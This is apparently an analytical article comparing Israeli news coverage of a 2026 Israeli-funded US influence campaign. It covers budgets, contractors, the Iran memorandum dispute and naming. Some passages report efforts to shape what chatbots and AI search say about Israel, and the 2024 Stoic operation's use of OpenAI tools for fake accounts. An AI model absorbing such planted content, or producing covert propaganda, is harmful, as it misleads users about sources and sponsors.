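Ynet had made a similar mistake the year before, when it headlined its article on the first filings *Israel to spend over half a billion shekels turning ChatGPT into public diplomacy tool*. That figure was the 545 million shekels, about $145 million, that the government had allocated to all its public diplomacy in 2025. Parscale's contract was then worth $6 million, about 4% of that, and chatbots were only part of the work. Both articles explain in the text what the sum covers, but their headlines attribute all of it to the most novel technique. The 2025 headline was worse because it exaggerated the cost at least twenty-fold.

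### The budget for hasbara

In March 2026 Israeli lawmakers approved a national budget with roughly $730 million for public diplomacy. The money funds many kinds of work worldwide. Part of the 2025 allocation, for instance, paid for a "media war room" that monitors 250 outlets, and about $40 million went on hosting foreign delegations. The Journal's $50 million equals about 7% of the 2026 budget. The real share is probably somewhat lower, because the first contracts date from 2025 and some of the money must have come from that year's budget. Without the initial $6 million, Clock Tower X's receipts would equal 5 to 6% of the 2026 budget.

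The Journal had already reported a budget of more than $700 million, which it attributed to Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar. The Jerusalem Post put the figure at $730 million and compared it with $150 million in 2025. These details were useful but not new, since the Post had printed both numbers in April and The Intercept had used them in May. The Post also wrote that "that sum" was more than 20 times what hasbara had typically received. Its April article makes clear that "that sum" was the $150 million, but the sentence comes directly under a subheading about record spending in 2026, so a reader could easily apply it to the $730 million.

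The $150 million figure does not cover the whole 2025 hasbara budget, which the Quincy Institute puts at more than $190 million. The institute's notes refer to a September 2025 Haaretz report on an extra 150 million shekels for the Foreign Ministry. Added to the original 545 million shekels ($150 million), that makes 695 million shekels, or about $190 million at the same exchange rate. The Post's "more than four times" is therefore right for the original allocation but slightly too high for the full year.

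Most reports describe the increase as fourfold, although $730 million is nearly five times $150 million. The difference comes from the exchange rate. Sa'ar and Finance Minister Bezalel Smotrich proposed 2.35 billion shekels for 2026, which is 4.3 times 545 million. The shekel rose against the dollar in between, so the increase looks bigger in dollars. The exchange rate probably also explains why the Quincy Institute converts the 2.35 billion shekels to $750 million while other sources give $730 million.

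Eichner's article is harder to reconcile with the other reports. It starts from the same 545 million shekels, but reports that Sa'ar secured "an additional 2 billion shekels" for 2026 and 2027 together. That is about $620 million at the exchange rate used for the $730 million figure. Spread evenly, it would be $310 million a year, less than half the figure in the other reports, and the Journal's $50 million would be 16% of one year's funding. Eichner may have rounded the 2.35 billion and been vague about the dates, or left out funds the ministry already had. The 2.35 billion looks more reliable as a figure for 2026 because it comes with a specific proposal and fits what the lawmakers later approved, though the ministry may intend to spend part of it in 2027.

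Eichner's was the only Israeli article that week to give the budget in shekels and describe how the Foreign Ministry handled the money. It was a response to Time's article and appeared the day before the Journal's. The summaries of the Journal's findings had no new figures for the campaign itself. The contract, the payments to Sparkfire, the Salem advertising and the $4,500 for the Rouses' company were all in the American reports.

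The Quincy Institute gives a larger figure, writing in its study that Israel has spent more than $1 billion on public diplomacy since October 2023. Elsewhere in the study it describes the $1 billion as "allocated", which is more accurate because about $750 million of it appears to be the budget for 2026, and the year was far from over when the study came out. The institute is careful with the American filings, but here it counted budgeted money as spent.

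### The $400 billion attributed to Qatar

Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, told the Journal that Israel was on track to spend more than any other country on influence efforts known to the US government, and added that others, such as Qatar, had spent large sums over the years. Ynet's report of the remark included no figure for Qatar. The Jerusalem Post wrote that Qatar and similar nations had spent "around $400 billion" on swaying Americans, citing a June memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that supports Israel.

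The $400 billion figure cannot be right as the Post presents it. It is almost twice Qatar's annual economic output of a little over $200 billion. It is also about 40 times China's public diplomacy spending, which the Post's April article put at more than $10 billion. The United States spends an estimated $2.3 billion.

The Post did not say what period or kinds of spending the $400 billion covers. The figure may be an error for $400 million, a plausible total for several years of lobbying and public relations. Or the memo's total may include Qatari investments and purchases in the United States, which can build goodwill but are mostly commercial. The memo does not support the Post's sentence in either case. The Post's figure for Qatar is 8,000 times the Journal's $50 million, and because it comes directly after Cleveland-Stout's remark, it makes Israel's effort look trivial next to Qatar's.

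A fairer comparison uses the American filings for both countries. According to the Quincy Institute, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have each spent more than Israel under FARA over the past ten years. Israel's spending is on course to more than triple between 2024 and 2026, which would make it the top spender in 2026. So Cleveland-Stout's statement holds for 2026, but a defender of Israel could fairly reply that its rivals have done this on a larger scale for longer.

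Even these totals are rough. Israel's totals include the World Zionist Organization, which spends most of its money on everyday operations. Qatar's would not include its donations to American think tanks, although it is their third-largest donor among foreign governments. They would also not include state funding of the television network Al Jazeera, the full extent of which Qatar does not disclose.

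## Which ministries and contractors ran the campaign

The Foreign Ministry set the policy for Parscale's contract, the largest in the campaign, and almost certainly provided the money. The advertising group Havas signed the contract, and Clock Tower X and its subcontractors did the work. The Government Advertising Agency, which produces and buys advertisements for the state, stood between the ministry and Havas. American filings often call the agency LAPAM, its Hebrew acronym.

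Israeli readers learned only part of this in July. Ynet's summary of the Wall Street Journal's article mentioned no ministry or agency except the Foreign Ministry. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel spends millions to influence US opinion, WSJ reports* also named Havas and Clock Tower X as the parties to the deal. The previous autumn, Ynet had described the whole contracting chain, including the advertising agency, in its article on the first filings.

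### From the Foreign Ministry to Clock Tower X

Gideon Sa'ar entered the governing coalition in September 2024 in exchange for more hasbara money, according to the Quincy Institute. The government then allocated the 545 million shekels that gave "Project 545" its name. Eran Shayovich, the Foreign Ministry's chief of staff, led the project. His team spent six weeks consulting about 800 people, including security analysts, a fashion model and a comedian. It spent another seven weeks testing parts of the plan.

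Shayovich is also the official Clock Tower X named as its contact, Responsible Statecraft reported when the contract was new. No other official has a documented role in both the policy and Parscale's contract.

In July Eichner also named the ministry's director general, Eden Bar Tal. Senior ministry officials told Eichner that much of the money had bypassed the ministry's professional channels and that Bar Tal and Shayovich were mainly responsible for managing it. These officials may belong to the departments that lost control of the budget, which would give them a reason to complain, but the American filing supports their account of Shayovich's importance. Eichner calls Shayovich an external adviser whom the minister brought in, while the American reports call him chief of staff. Both descriptions could be right if Sa'ar gave the post to an outsider.

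The next link, from the ministry to the advertising agency, is less well documented. Responsible Statecraft wrote in its first report on the contract that Havas was working for the ministry through the agency, and Ynet soon reported the same. The Quincy Institute found an Israeli procurement record of an earlier transfer of this kind, in which the ministry allotted more than $300,000 to the agency in April 2024 for "promoting content in the Iran campaign". No comparable record is known for Parscale's contract, so the claim that the ministry funded it rests on reporters' accounts and Shayovich's role.

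Haaretz reported on 6 November 2025 that Israel signed contracts "through the Foreign Ministry, the Tourism Ministry, and the Government Advertising Agency", according to the opening paragraphs reproduced in the blog post *Losing the Republican Base, Israel Pours Millions to Target Evangelicals and Churchgoers* (ktemoc, 2025). The Palestine News Network's summary, *From Churches to ChatGPT* (PNN, 2025), has the two ministries acting through the agency, which is less faithful to Haaretz but agrees better with Responsible Statecraft's account. Haaretz added the Tourism Ministry to earlier reports of the contracting chain, along with a total for Havas's Israeli business of more than $100 million since 2018.

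### Havas as intermediary

Havas Media Germany, in Frankfurt, issued the June 2026 contract on its letterhead. The contract has signature lines for Havas and Clock Tower X but none for an Israeli official. Clock Tower X told the Justice Department it would provide its services "in support of Havas' engagement by the State of Israel". So Clock Tower X is itself a subcontractor, and Sparkfire is one step further from the government.

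The Forward noted in 2025 that the contracts for Parscale, the influencer firm Bridges Partners and the church campaign all listed Havas as an intermediary. The Quincy Institute counts seven firms that Havas has subcontracted under FARA since 2024.

A Havas employee told the institute anonymously that Israel needed a middleman with a large network of creative agencies and media contacts. The employee also guessed that the German division does much of the work because Germans are more favourable to Israel than people elsewhere, but the first explanation seems sufficient. Havas also already knew the client, since its American arm, Havas Media Group USA (2018), had registered to represent Israel's Tourism Ministry.

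The arrangement makes it harder to tell which officials are responsible. The FARA form has a field for the officials a contractor deals with. Davis Media NY (2025), the firm of Jews_of_NY founder Yoav Davis, listed the Foreign Ministry as the body it represented but wrote "N/A, conducted through Havas" for the officials. The conservative news site The Daily Caller, which sold advertising space to a buyer listed as LAPAM, told Responsible Statecraft that it had not known what LAPAM was.

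Most of the people working on Clock Tower X's contract are employees of Convergence Media, a digital strategy firm led by Mike Shields, according to the Quincy Institute. Shields also runs Portman Road Strategies, one of the largest recipients of the Israeli money. He may therefore have been almost as involved in the daily work as Parscale, though none of the Israeli summaries seems to have emphasized his role.

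### Why the Tourism Ministry appears in the filings

The Tourism Ministry is named mainly in the filings of Targeted Communications Global, a Republican-aligned public relations firm. Its *Supplemental Statement* (2025) records that the firm stopped representing the Foreign Ministry on 29 August 2025. On the same day, the firm registered for a client it called "Ministry of Tourism (LAPAM)", through Havas's American arm. Its *Supplemental Statement* (2026) still used that name ten months later.

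In September 2025 the firm booked television appearances and pitched stories to Fox News, the New York Post and others, work unrelated to tourism. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel targets X users, right-wing media with $2 million ad push* describes a video campaign the firm oversaw from October, "Freedom Not Terror", including an advertisement claiming that Iran "built sleeper cells in the U.S." Israel paid the firm $9.9 million, which is probably not included in the Journal's $50 million figure.

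Another contractor, Piro, names the advertising agency without any ministry. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* found that Piro worked with LAPAM and that its filings included two Havas invoices. The trade site Everything-PR reports that Piro's July 2026 filing names Havas Media Germany, acting on LAPAM's behalf, as the client. Four contractors thus describe much the same client in four ways:

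| Contractor | Israeli client in the filings | Havas company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clock Tower X | State of Israel | Havas Media Germany |
| Davis Media NY | Government of Israel, Foreign Ministry | Havas Media Group Germany |
| Targeted Communications Global | Ministry of Tourism (LAPAM) | Havas Media Group USA |
| Piro | LAPAM | Havas Media Germany |

The tourism label is probably left over from Havas's earlier work promoting Israel as a travel destination. Targeted Communications may have copied the client's name from an old contract or registration. The government may instead have expanded an existing tourism contract to cover the new work, so the Tourism Ministry could still be a formal party to it or even a source of money. The filings don't show which explanation is correct, but they make it very unlikely that the ministry had any say in the messages.

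Haaretz's reference to the Tourism Ministry may well come from filings like these. The owners of Bridges Partners, Yair Levy and Uri Steinberg, are both former Tourism Ministry officials, according to PNN. Their old jobs may explain how they got the work, but the Quincy Institute describes Bridges as working for the Foreign Ministry.

### The Prime Minister's Office and the Diaspora Affairs Ministry

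There is little evidence that the Prime Minister's Office had a role. Ynet wrote in autumn 2025 that the office and the Foreign Ministry were both expanding their work with influencers, then immediately described the Esther Project, the programme Bridges ran. Netanyahu did support using influencers, and told a group of them that September that Israel had to fight back with "our influencers". But it is unclear whether the influencers he met were the ones Bridges was paying.

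Two people connect the office with the campaign. Shayovich worked there before joining the Foreign Ministry, and the Esther Project documents list a former media adviser to Netanyahu among the people to be paid. Neither connection is evidence that the office paid for or supervised a contract. Netanyahu shares political responsibility for the campaign as head of the government, but that does not mean his staff ran it.

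The Diaspora Affairs Ministry, under Amichai Chikli, does not appear as a client in any of the contracts that make up the $50 million. Chikli met a group of young American influencers who visited Israel in 2025, but the Foreign Ministry paid for that trip. His ministry has a separate channel, Voices of Israel, a public-private partnership that funds pro-Israel groups abroad. Voices of Israel is easy to confuse with the Foreign Ministry's work, partly because it moved from the Strategic Affairs Ministry to the Foreign Ministry before Diaspora Affairs took it over.

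Voices of Israel has its own plans for AI. Haaretz described one of them, Project Max, in the same article as Parscale's contract. According to PNN's summary, the plan was for a "technological war room" that combined human influencers with automated accounts. *Documents expose Israel’s state-funded propaganda network* (Bartal and Al Magrebi, 2026) covers files that became public by accident and concern Voices of Israel rather than the Foreign Ministry's contracts. The files show think tanks, media outlets, universities and activists seeking millions of dollars from the Israeli government to shape opinion around the world.

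The Foreign Ministry's contractors in the present campaign registered under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, but in 2018 Israeli officials discussed how Voices of Israel could avoid registering, according to a leaked legal memo cited by the Quincy Institute. The memo said registration would damage the reputation of American groups that took Israeli money.

### The Stoic operation of 2024

Chikli's ministry was at the centre of an earlier scandal over AI and American opinion. On 5 June 2024 The New York Times reported that the ministry had commissioned a covert campaign and hired Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, to run it for about $2 million. AllSides' *Israel Secretly Targets U.S. Lawmakers With Influence Campaign on Gaza War* (2024) reproduces the opening of the report, which cites four Israeli officials as the source for the ministry's role. The main targets were Black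 Democratic lawmakers and young progressives, according to The Week's *Israel targets US in secret influence campaign*. Parscale's work, by contrast, is aimed mostly at conservatives.

Stoic used invented people and websites that hid their sponsor. Ynetnews' *Israel runs covert influence campaign targeting US lawmakers, report* reported that Meta had removed 510 Facebook and 32 Instagram accounts tied to the operation. OpenAI found that Stoic had used OpenAI's tools to write articles and comments for the fake accounts.

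The Israeli watchdog FakeReporter connected five websites to Stoic. The sites shared an internet address, and their publicly available source code contained Stoic's domain name, according to *How Israel tried to use AI to covertly sway Americans about Gaza*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR carried by Michigan Public.

Chikli denied the reports and accused FakeReporter of slandering Israel and its soldiers. The technical evidence is strong, but it connects the websites only to Stoic. The evidence linking Stoic to the ministry comes from the four officials and from documents the Times obtained. It is good evidence and more convincing than Chikli's denial, but outsiders cannot check it as they can check Parscale's contract.

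Michael Oren, a former Israeli ambassador to Washington, called the operation "inappropriate interference" in an ally's politics and asked for an Israeli investigation. He later appeared in the Freedom Not Terror advertisement about sleeper cells. If he knew how the firm would use his interview, he evidently did not object to all Israeli campaigning in America.

The "Friends for Peace" texts used invented senders, as Stoic did. The main legal difference between the two operations is that Clock Tower X registered and Stoic did not, so reporters could trace the money to Sparkfire through Clock Tower X's filings but had no such record for Stoic.

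### Official replies and oversight

The Foreign Ministry gave its most detailed reply in November 2025, before the Journal's article. It told Haaretz that claims about geofencing and payments to influencers were "false" and part of a "coordinated disinformation campaign against Israel". It said its activities until then had consisted only of exhibitions and digital installations about the October 7 attack.

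The ministry's reply may have been literally true if it meant only the church campaign, which changed direction. But the contractor's filings had proposed geofencing and hiring influencers "in exchange for favorable coverage". If the ministry meant the whole campaign, the reply would be wrong, because Clock Tower X had by then been publishing articles for chatbots for weeks.

No official Israeli reply to the Journal's findings has appeared in the news coverage since July 2026. The articles compared here also don't mention a parliamentary question or a state audit, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because the Knesset and the State Comptroller publish much that newspapers don't report. One earlier parliamentary intervention pushed for more spending. In November 2023, a ministry official told a Knesset subcommittee that the money for hasbara had run out. The subcommittee's chairman,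 Ze'ev Elkin, compared this to telling soldiers not to fire because it was expensive, and the ministry soon received another 100 million shekels.

Most of the public information comes from American oversight, which has gaps. Targeted Communications reported payments of $500,000 and $250,000 to a "U.S.-based consulting firm" without naming it. Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute argues that the law requires the company to name the firm. In November 2025, the institute and the campaign group Public Citizen asked the Justice Department to make Bridges disclose which influencers it was paying. None of those influencers had registered when the institute published its study.

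In October, The Jerusalem Post's opinion article *Israel’s 'hasbara' overhaul raises questions over coordination, leadership* still asked who was in charge. The contracts had continued in the meantime. Piro's updated agreement is dated 20 July, two days after the Journal's article, and on 31 July three more people registered to work for Clock Tower X, according to the U.S. Department of Justice index.

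## What the campaign was meant to achieve, and what to call it

The campaign had at least two aims: to answer hostile claims about Israel and Jews online, and to keep young American conservatives on Israel's side. US officials suspected it was also meant to turn Trump's supporters against his agreement with Iran. Parscale denies this, and the published evidence for it is weak.

### The stated aims

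Clock Tower X registered in 2025 to help develop what its filings call a "nationwide campaign in the United States to combat antisemitism". The FARA (2026) form that a new member of the team filed on 31 July 2026 gives the same purpose in almost the same words, even though Israel had since tripled the firm's monthly rate and gone to war with Iran alongside the United States. People who register for the firm are probably copying a standard sentence.

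The contract's targets are mostly about reach. At least 80% of the content had to be for Generation Z, and the campaign had to generate 50 million impressions a month, according to Yeshiva World News' *Israel Paid Trump's Former Campaign Manager $1.5 Million A Month*, a summary of Time's article. An impression is one appearance of a post or advertisement on a screen, so one person can account for many. The firm also agreed to influence how chatbots describe Israel and the war. None of these targets required it to publish anything about antisemitism.

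Much of what the firm published in June was about other subjects. Allyvia's *From Aid to Alliance* (2026) argues that the United States gains as much from the relationship as Israel does. Innovascope, another of the firm's sites, called Israel America's "secret weapon" in the global technology race, and a third site, Cognitura, accused Hamas of torturing Gazans in hospitals and schools. Clock Tower X's *Iran's War Against the West Is No Longer in the Shadows* (2026) comes closest to the registered purpose, with a section on Iranian plots against Jewish communities abroad, but most of it is about the threat from Iran in general.

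Parscale may not see a difference between defending Israel and fighting antisemitism. He told the Washington Examiner that he had begun this work three years earlier because he "saw a rise in Jewish hatred", and he told the Journal that the "existential threat to Israel is misinformation, from any side", according to The Jerusalem Post. Someone who believes that false claims about Israel cause hatred of Jews could sincerely describe a page on missile defence as work against antisemitism. But an American reading that description in the filings would get a poor idea of what Israel was paying for.

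The other aim Parscale gave the Journal was to learn Americans' concerns about Israel, answer them and report back. This is closer to a method, and it doesn't specify which Americans he had in mind. A Foreign Ministry official told Time that the ministry wanted to stop young conservatives from drifting away from Israel, and Ynetnews reported that Parscale acknowledged this goal to Time. The official was anonymous, but the contractor and the client agree, so this is the best-supported of the political aims. Parscale had argued that he was uniquely able to reach young conservatives because he had worked for Trump and knew the MAGA movement.

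Foreign Minister Sa'ar's phrase "to shape consciousness", which Ynet and CTech both repeated from the Journal, is much vaguer. Sa'ar used it in late 2025 about the whole 2026 hasbara budget, which pays for work around the world. It sounds more sinister in English than it probably did in Hebrew, where officials often speak of a battle over "consciousness" when they mean public opinion. Eran Shayovich, the ministry official who oversaw Parscale's contract, described the general aim more plainly in a LinkedIn post that Responsible Statecraft quoted. He wrote that Israel's image had been at "one of its lowest points" and that in the past year "we began to fight back seriously".

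### The dispute over the Iran memorandum

On 17 June 2026 Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum of understanding. According to *The U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), a client guide by the law firm Gibson Dunn, the memorandum was meant to end the war permanently and gave the two sides 60 days to negotiate a full agreement. It left most of the hardest disputes for those negotiations.

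Time's case against the campaign starts with a senior US official who noticed that several pro-Trump influencers were posting much the same criticism of the memorandum and concluded that somebody was coordinating them. Time's sources had also described group chats in which firms linked to Parscale suggested wording to influencers and paid them by results. A senior intelligence official told the magazine that Americans "being paid by a foreign country" were trying to change the president's view, according to Raw Story. But one Trump official said only that they "suspected" Parscale was involved, Common Dreams reported.

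These accounts make the accusation plausible. The people who described the group chats said influencers received suggested wording, and the official who watched the posts said the wording looked coordinated. But neither suggested text about the memorandum nor a payment for a post about it seems to have surfaced. Eyal Yakoby, the one influencer named in the Israeli reports, said his paid work was on antisemitism.

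At least some of the posts also have a simpler explanation. Axios' *MAGA hawk mutiny deepens Trump's isolation on Iran* (2026) describes how hawkish Republicans openly opposed the memorandum from the day it was signed. They were also demanding to see the text. Influencers who already agreed with them and followed the same commentators would have made similar points without being paid.

How far this explains the posts depends on how alike they were, and Ynet's two articles of 14 July differ on that point. In the English article, the influencers posted "nearly identical messages", while in the Hebrew one they posted similar messages almost simultaneously. An editor seems to have attached the "almost" to the wrong word in one of them. Nearly identical wording from several accounts would be good evidence of a shared script, but similar criticism is unremarkable on the day of a major announcement.

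The web pages that Clock Tower X filed are further evidence, and they mostly favour Parscale. On 28 June, eleven days after the signing, Clock Tower X (2026) filed an Allyvia article that defended the agreement against critics who called it a retreat. The article argued that a joint statement by the United States and the Gulf states "tells a very different story", because it tied trade with Iran to Iran's conduct. The firm's 8 July filing contains PaxPoint's *Changing the Government, Keeping the Guns* (2026), about Hamas, and an article from a sister site, Justorium, about reported Iranian attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz. The Justorium article accused Iran of breaking the agreement "before the ink is dry", but added, "None of this means the memorandum should be abandoned."

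Both articles argue for strict terms that Iran would have found hard to accept, including an end to its support for armed groups. They might well leave a reader with less faith in the negotiations. But neither contains attacks on Trump or calls to oppose the memorandum, which the accusation would lead one to expect.

The filings aren't enough to clear the influencers, though. They could omit posts arranged in a private chat, and a firm that sends its material to Trump's Justice Department has an obvious reason to leave out criticism of Trump.

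### Vance's accusation and Parscale's denial

Vice President Vance made the charge much more forcefully on Joe Rogan's podcast on 15 July. He spoke of a "very discreet, extremely well-funded campaign" to derail the negotiations, and said that people paid by a former Trump campaign official were "attacking me viciously". He cited Time's article for the payments, so his remarks do not independently confirm them.

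Vance also made a broader claim that didn't depend on Time. He said he knew "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that some people in the Israeli government were trying to change American opinion in order to prolong the war. As vice president and recent leader of the talks with Iran, he may have seen intelligence on this, but he gave no details. He did not accuse the whole government, and he praised the Israeli ambassador.

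*Netanyahu Aims To Influence US-Iran Deal Through US Media Figures, Senators*, on the anti-interventionist site Antiwar.com, offers some independent support for the broader claim. It summarizes a CNN report citing an Israeli official, who said Netanyahu hoped to influence the terms of the final deal through right-wing media figures. The only one CNN named was the broadcaster Mark Levin, who would probably have criticised the memorandum without being paid. Persuading a sympathetic broadcaster is also ordinary politics, and trying to influence a deal's terms is less ambitious than trying to derail it.

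Parscale told Time that he had never paid for, organised or joined "any effort to undermine President Trump", and his denial specifically covered the memorandum. He told the Washington Examiner that there was not "a single shred of evidence" against him. That goes too far, since the testimony about the group chats is some evidence, but nobody has published proof.

The Examiner pointed out that Clock Tower X had registered months before the war began. That timing shows that Israel didn't hire Parscale to fight the memorandum, but not what his network did later. Shaw found that Parscale's websites had turned to the Iran war within days of the first strikes, and the contract in force in July was dated two weeks before the memorandum was signed.

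Israeli officials probably tried to influence American opinion on the agreement, or at least to harden its terms. They may have used Parscale's network, but the published evidence doesn't establish that. The agreement "quickly fell apart", according to Axios' *Vance reaches out to Jewish Republicans in Vegas speech* (2026), but that doesn't help settle the question, because the reported attacks on shipping had put it under strain before Time's article came out.

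### How the Israeli outlets presented the charge

The headline of Ynet's *מנהל הקמפיין של טראמפ* (2026), the Hebrew article of 14 July, translates in full as "Trump's campaign manager – whom Israel hired to change public opinion on the agreement with Iran". It presents the disputed aim as a fact and as the reason Israel hired Parscale. That can't have been the reason, because Israel hired him in September 2025, five months before the war and nine months before there was a memorandum.

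The article's text makes a weaker claim than its headline. It says the campaign aimed to strengthen Israel's position among young conservatives and Trump supporters and that, according to American officials, it was eventually also meant to influence debate over Trump's Iran policy. The subheading goes further than the text but not as far as the headline, reporting as the investigation's finding that influencers Parscale had recruited also worked against the president's policy.

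Ynet's English headline, that Israel hired Parscale "to sway MAGA over Iran deal", has the same problem, although it adds the word "report". The English text is the most cautious version. Ynet writes there that US officials "became concerned" that the campaign "may also have influenced" the debate, which is a claim about its effect, not anyone's intention.

Ynet chose to emphasize Iran. Time's own headline was "Trump's Ex-Campaign Manager Is Running An Israeli Influence Operation Targeting the MAGA Base", as quoted in *The Truth About Foreign Influence Campaigns in America on Social Media* (2026), a page on the podcaster Megyn Kelly's website. The headline doesn't mention the memorandum, but it does mention the audience, and there is good evidence that the campaign targeted that audience.

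The Jerusalem Post's headline doesn't have this problem, but its summary of the Journal's article says that Time reported "Parscale ran a campaign denouncing the US-Iran ceasefire". That is a stronger claim than the officials' suspicions. The Post printed Parscale's denial further down.

Two Israeli outlets drew nearly opposite conclusions from Vance's interview. Ynet wrote that he had "continued his sharp criticism of Israel", and opened with his remarks on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein's alleged ties to Israeli intelligence. The Jerusalem Post wrote that he had "downplayed" Israel's alleged influence on US policy in the war. The interview supports both readings. Vance accused Israeli officials of manipulating Americans, but he also said that Trump had decided on his own to strike Iran. He said he did not mind foreign governments trying to influence the United States, which was "the nature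 of the beast", but it bothered him when American leaders let it affect their judgement.

The Post's opening is still misleading, because the accusation was the news and the Post led with the milder half of the interview. The paper made up for this by quoting Vance at great length, so readers could judge for themselves. Israel National News, the English site of the right-wing broadcaster Arutz Sheva, was the most exact about whom he had accused, quoting his phrase "certain elements within the Israeli government".

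### Hasbara, influence campaign or influence operation

The outlets also used different names for the work. NEWSru.co.il's *TIME* (2026), for example, reported on 14 July that Israel had hired Parscale for an "influence campaign", while Israel National News used the blandest term, "digital campaign".

| Outlet | What it called the work |
| --- | --- |
| Ynet, Hebrew, 19 July | Influence operation |
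| Walla | Influence operation |
| CTech | Influence campaign; also "influence operations" |
| Ynet, English, 19 July | Influence campaign |
| NEWSru.co.il, 14 July | Influence campaign |
| MigNews | Campaign to influence public opinion |
| Israel National News | Digital campaign |
| Globes | Experiment |
| The Jerusalem Post | Campaign; "hasbara" for the budget |

The Israeli press made little use of Israel's own term, "hasbara". The Jerusalem Post used it for the government's spending on public diplomacy, but wrote of "campaigns" when covering Parscale. The other outlets were retelling American articles and mostly kept American vocabulary. "Influence operation", the harshest of the terms, was in Time's headline five days before it appeared in Ynet's and Walla's.

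A project can be both hasbara and an influence operation. The word "hasbara" describes the work as its sponsors see it. An influence operation is an organised effort to change a foreign public's opinions, often with its sponsor hidden or hard to identify.

Hasbara has not always been done openly. In 2009, according to the NPR report carried by Michigan Public, a Foreign Ministry official told an Israeli newspaper that the ministry was hiring people to write social media messages in foreign languages, and that they did not have to identify themselves as working for the government. So a project can be called hasbara whether or not its audience knew who was paying for it.

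The term "influence campaign" fits Parscale's work because a foreign government paid him to change what Americans think of it. He presents the work as a fight against misinformation, but the term would fit even if every claim he published was true. "Influence operation" is harder to judge, because most readers will take it to mean that somebody concealed the sponsor, and Clock Tower X did that in some parts of the campaign but not in others.

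### Whether the texts named their sponsor

The web pages and social media posts in the firm's filings carry the notice that names Israel as the sponsor. A mass email dated 23 June has the notice in capitals at the top and bottom. The email also asks recipients to forward it to three friends and to pass on its "key message" in person. A forwarded copy would still carry the notice, but someone who heard the message in conversation would not know that it came from Israel.

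In the opening text message that Responsible Statecraft printed in February, the sender gives a first name and the name of the group, asks for a moment to chat about Israel, and explains how to stop the messages. The message does not mention Israel's government, Clock Tower X or any sponsor.

Some recipients could have found out who was behind the messages by replying or following the links. In one conversation the sender acknowledged Clock Tower X and the State of Israel, and in another admitted that the campaign used "different names". Many of the links led to labelled websites, or to videos with the notice at the end. But Responsible Statecraft reported that most recipients were confused about who was writing to them and why. One student, who had received a video, thought he might be talking to "some Israeli guy".

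In the published examples, the opening texts did not disclose the sponsor, though at least one conversation eventually did. The practice may have changed after February, but Beth Surdut's account from June suggests that it hadn't. She had to look up Friends for Peace herself, and found nothing. A filed script with the notice in its first message would be good evidence to the contrary. None has appeared in the press coverage, but Clock Tower X files so much material that reporters could easily have missed one.

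The filings do contain the group's name. On 26 March, Clock Tower X (2026) filed a Factsignal page on the Iran war whose footer includes the words "Friends for Peace" near the notice naming Israel. The firm was therefore using the name in its own labelled material two months before reporters found the payments to Sparkfire. This adds to the already strong evidence connecting the texts to Clock Tower X. It would have been little help to Surdut, who would have had to know which of the firm's websites to check.

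The texts also misled people about who was writing. Even if humans took part in the conversations, as Sparkfire says, "John" and "Emma" were at best names on a shared script. The FARA notice would not have corrected this impression, because it identifies the sponsor but does not disclose whether a machine wrote the message.

"Influence operation" is therefore a fair name for the texting, even in the narrower sense that implies concealment. It would also be fair for the influencers' posts if Time's sources are right about the group chats and the influencers did not say that they were being paid. "Influence campaign" is more accurate for the whole campaign, because the websites, the emails and the registration named Israel. "Influence operation" does fit all of the unregistered Stoic operation of 2024, which relied on fake accounts, as The New Republic's *How Israel Used Fake Social Media Accounts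 to Target Black Democrats* describes.

Ynet and Walla were right about the most expensive known part of the campaign but somewhat unfair to the rest. The Jerusalem Post's word, "campaign", is safe but less specific than the evidence allowed.

### The argument from rival campaigns

Israel's allies argue that it has to run a campaign like this because Iran and the pro-Palestinian movement run their own. Ynet reported this argument in its last sentence and CTech just before the critics' reply, but neither gave an example of a campaign by Iran or the pro-Palestinian movement.

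In March, Lachter (2026) described an analysis of posts from the first days of the war in the Fox News article *Iran-linked influence campaign pushes anti-Israel messaging disguised as US voices*. The analysis found foreign-based accounts pushing the claims that the war was a "betrayal of MAGA" and that the United States was fighting "on behalf of Israel". If Iran was behind the accounts, it was covertly doing what Israel's defenders say it does, and to the same conservative audience that Parscale wanted to reach.

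However, a foreign account is not necessarily run by the Iranian government, and prominent Americans such as Tucker Carlson and Marjorie Taylor Greene were making similar arguments under their own names. Similar posts led Fox's source to suspect Iran and Time's source to suspect Israel, but in both cases many real Americans held the view that the posts expressed. Anyone who discounts the evidence against Parscale for this reason should also discount some of the evidence against Iran.

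Qatar has spent heavily for years to influence American opinion, much of it through registered agents, which supports the argument that Israel is doing what other governments do. Vance, who complained to Rogan that people accuse him of being under Qatar's influence, accepts that much. The pro-Palestinian movement is the weakest of the three comparisons. Some groups in it may have foreign backing, but many of its supporters are Americans expressing their own opinions, with no foreign sponsor to disclose.

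Israel has a real case for making its arguments in the United States and spending money on it. Achiya Schatz of the Israeli watchdog FakeReporter, a critic of such campaigns, told NPR in 2024 that Israelis feel "attacked around the clock on social media", and that many of them think it reasonable to fight back. But this argument does much less to justify the anonymous texts, because Israel could have answered Iran's claims just as well in messages that disclosed at the start who had paid for them, though fewer people might have replied.

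## Israeli criticism of the campaign's effectiveness, and the evidence

Israeli commentators were calling the campaign a failure within days of Time's article, although nobody had published data that could show whether it worked. American support for Israel fell while the campaign was running, so the campaign did not reverse the decline, but it may still have been effective if support would have fallen further without it. Most critics did not distinguish between failing to reverse the decline and having no effect.

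### Ynet's criticism in July

Ynet published its harshest criticism before the Journal's article came out. On 14 July, the subheading of Ynetnews' summary of Time's investigation described frustration in Jerusalem and quoted a complaint about Parscale: "He was supposed to make things better. Things have only gotten worse." The quotation came from an unnamed Israeli official who had spoken to Time. Ynet attributed the frustration to "Jerusalem", which made one official's complaint look like the whole government's.

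Three days later Eichner used the quotation again in different words: "We paid a lot of money, but the situation only kept getting worse." Eichner wrote, accurately, that a senior official "was quoted" as saying this, but didn't say by whom. The complaint also changed from one about Parscale to one about what Israel got for its money. The official may have told Time both things, but more likely the wording changed when it was translated into Hebrew and back, as it did in Ynet's summary of the Journal.

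The headline of the Hebrew original on Ynet calls the campaign "failed". The Hebrew subheading attributes the judgement to "experts" who consider the results poor, without naming them. The English subheading omits the experts and states as fact that the efforts "failed to improve Israel's image".

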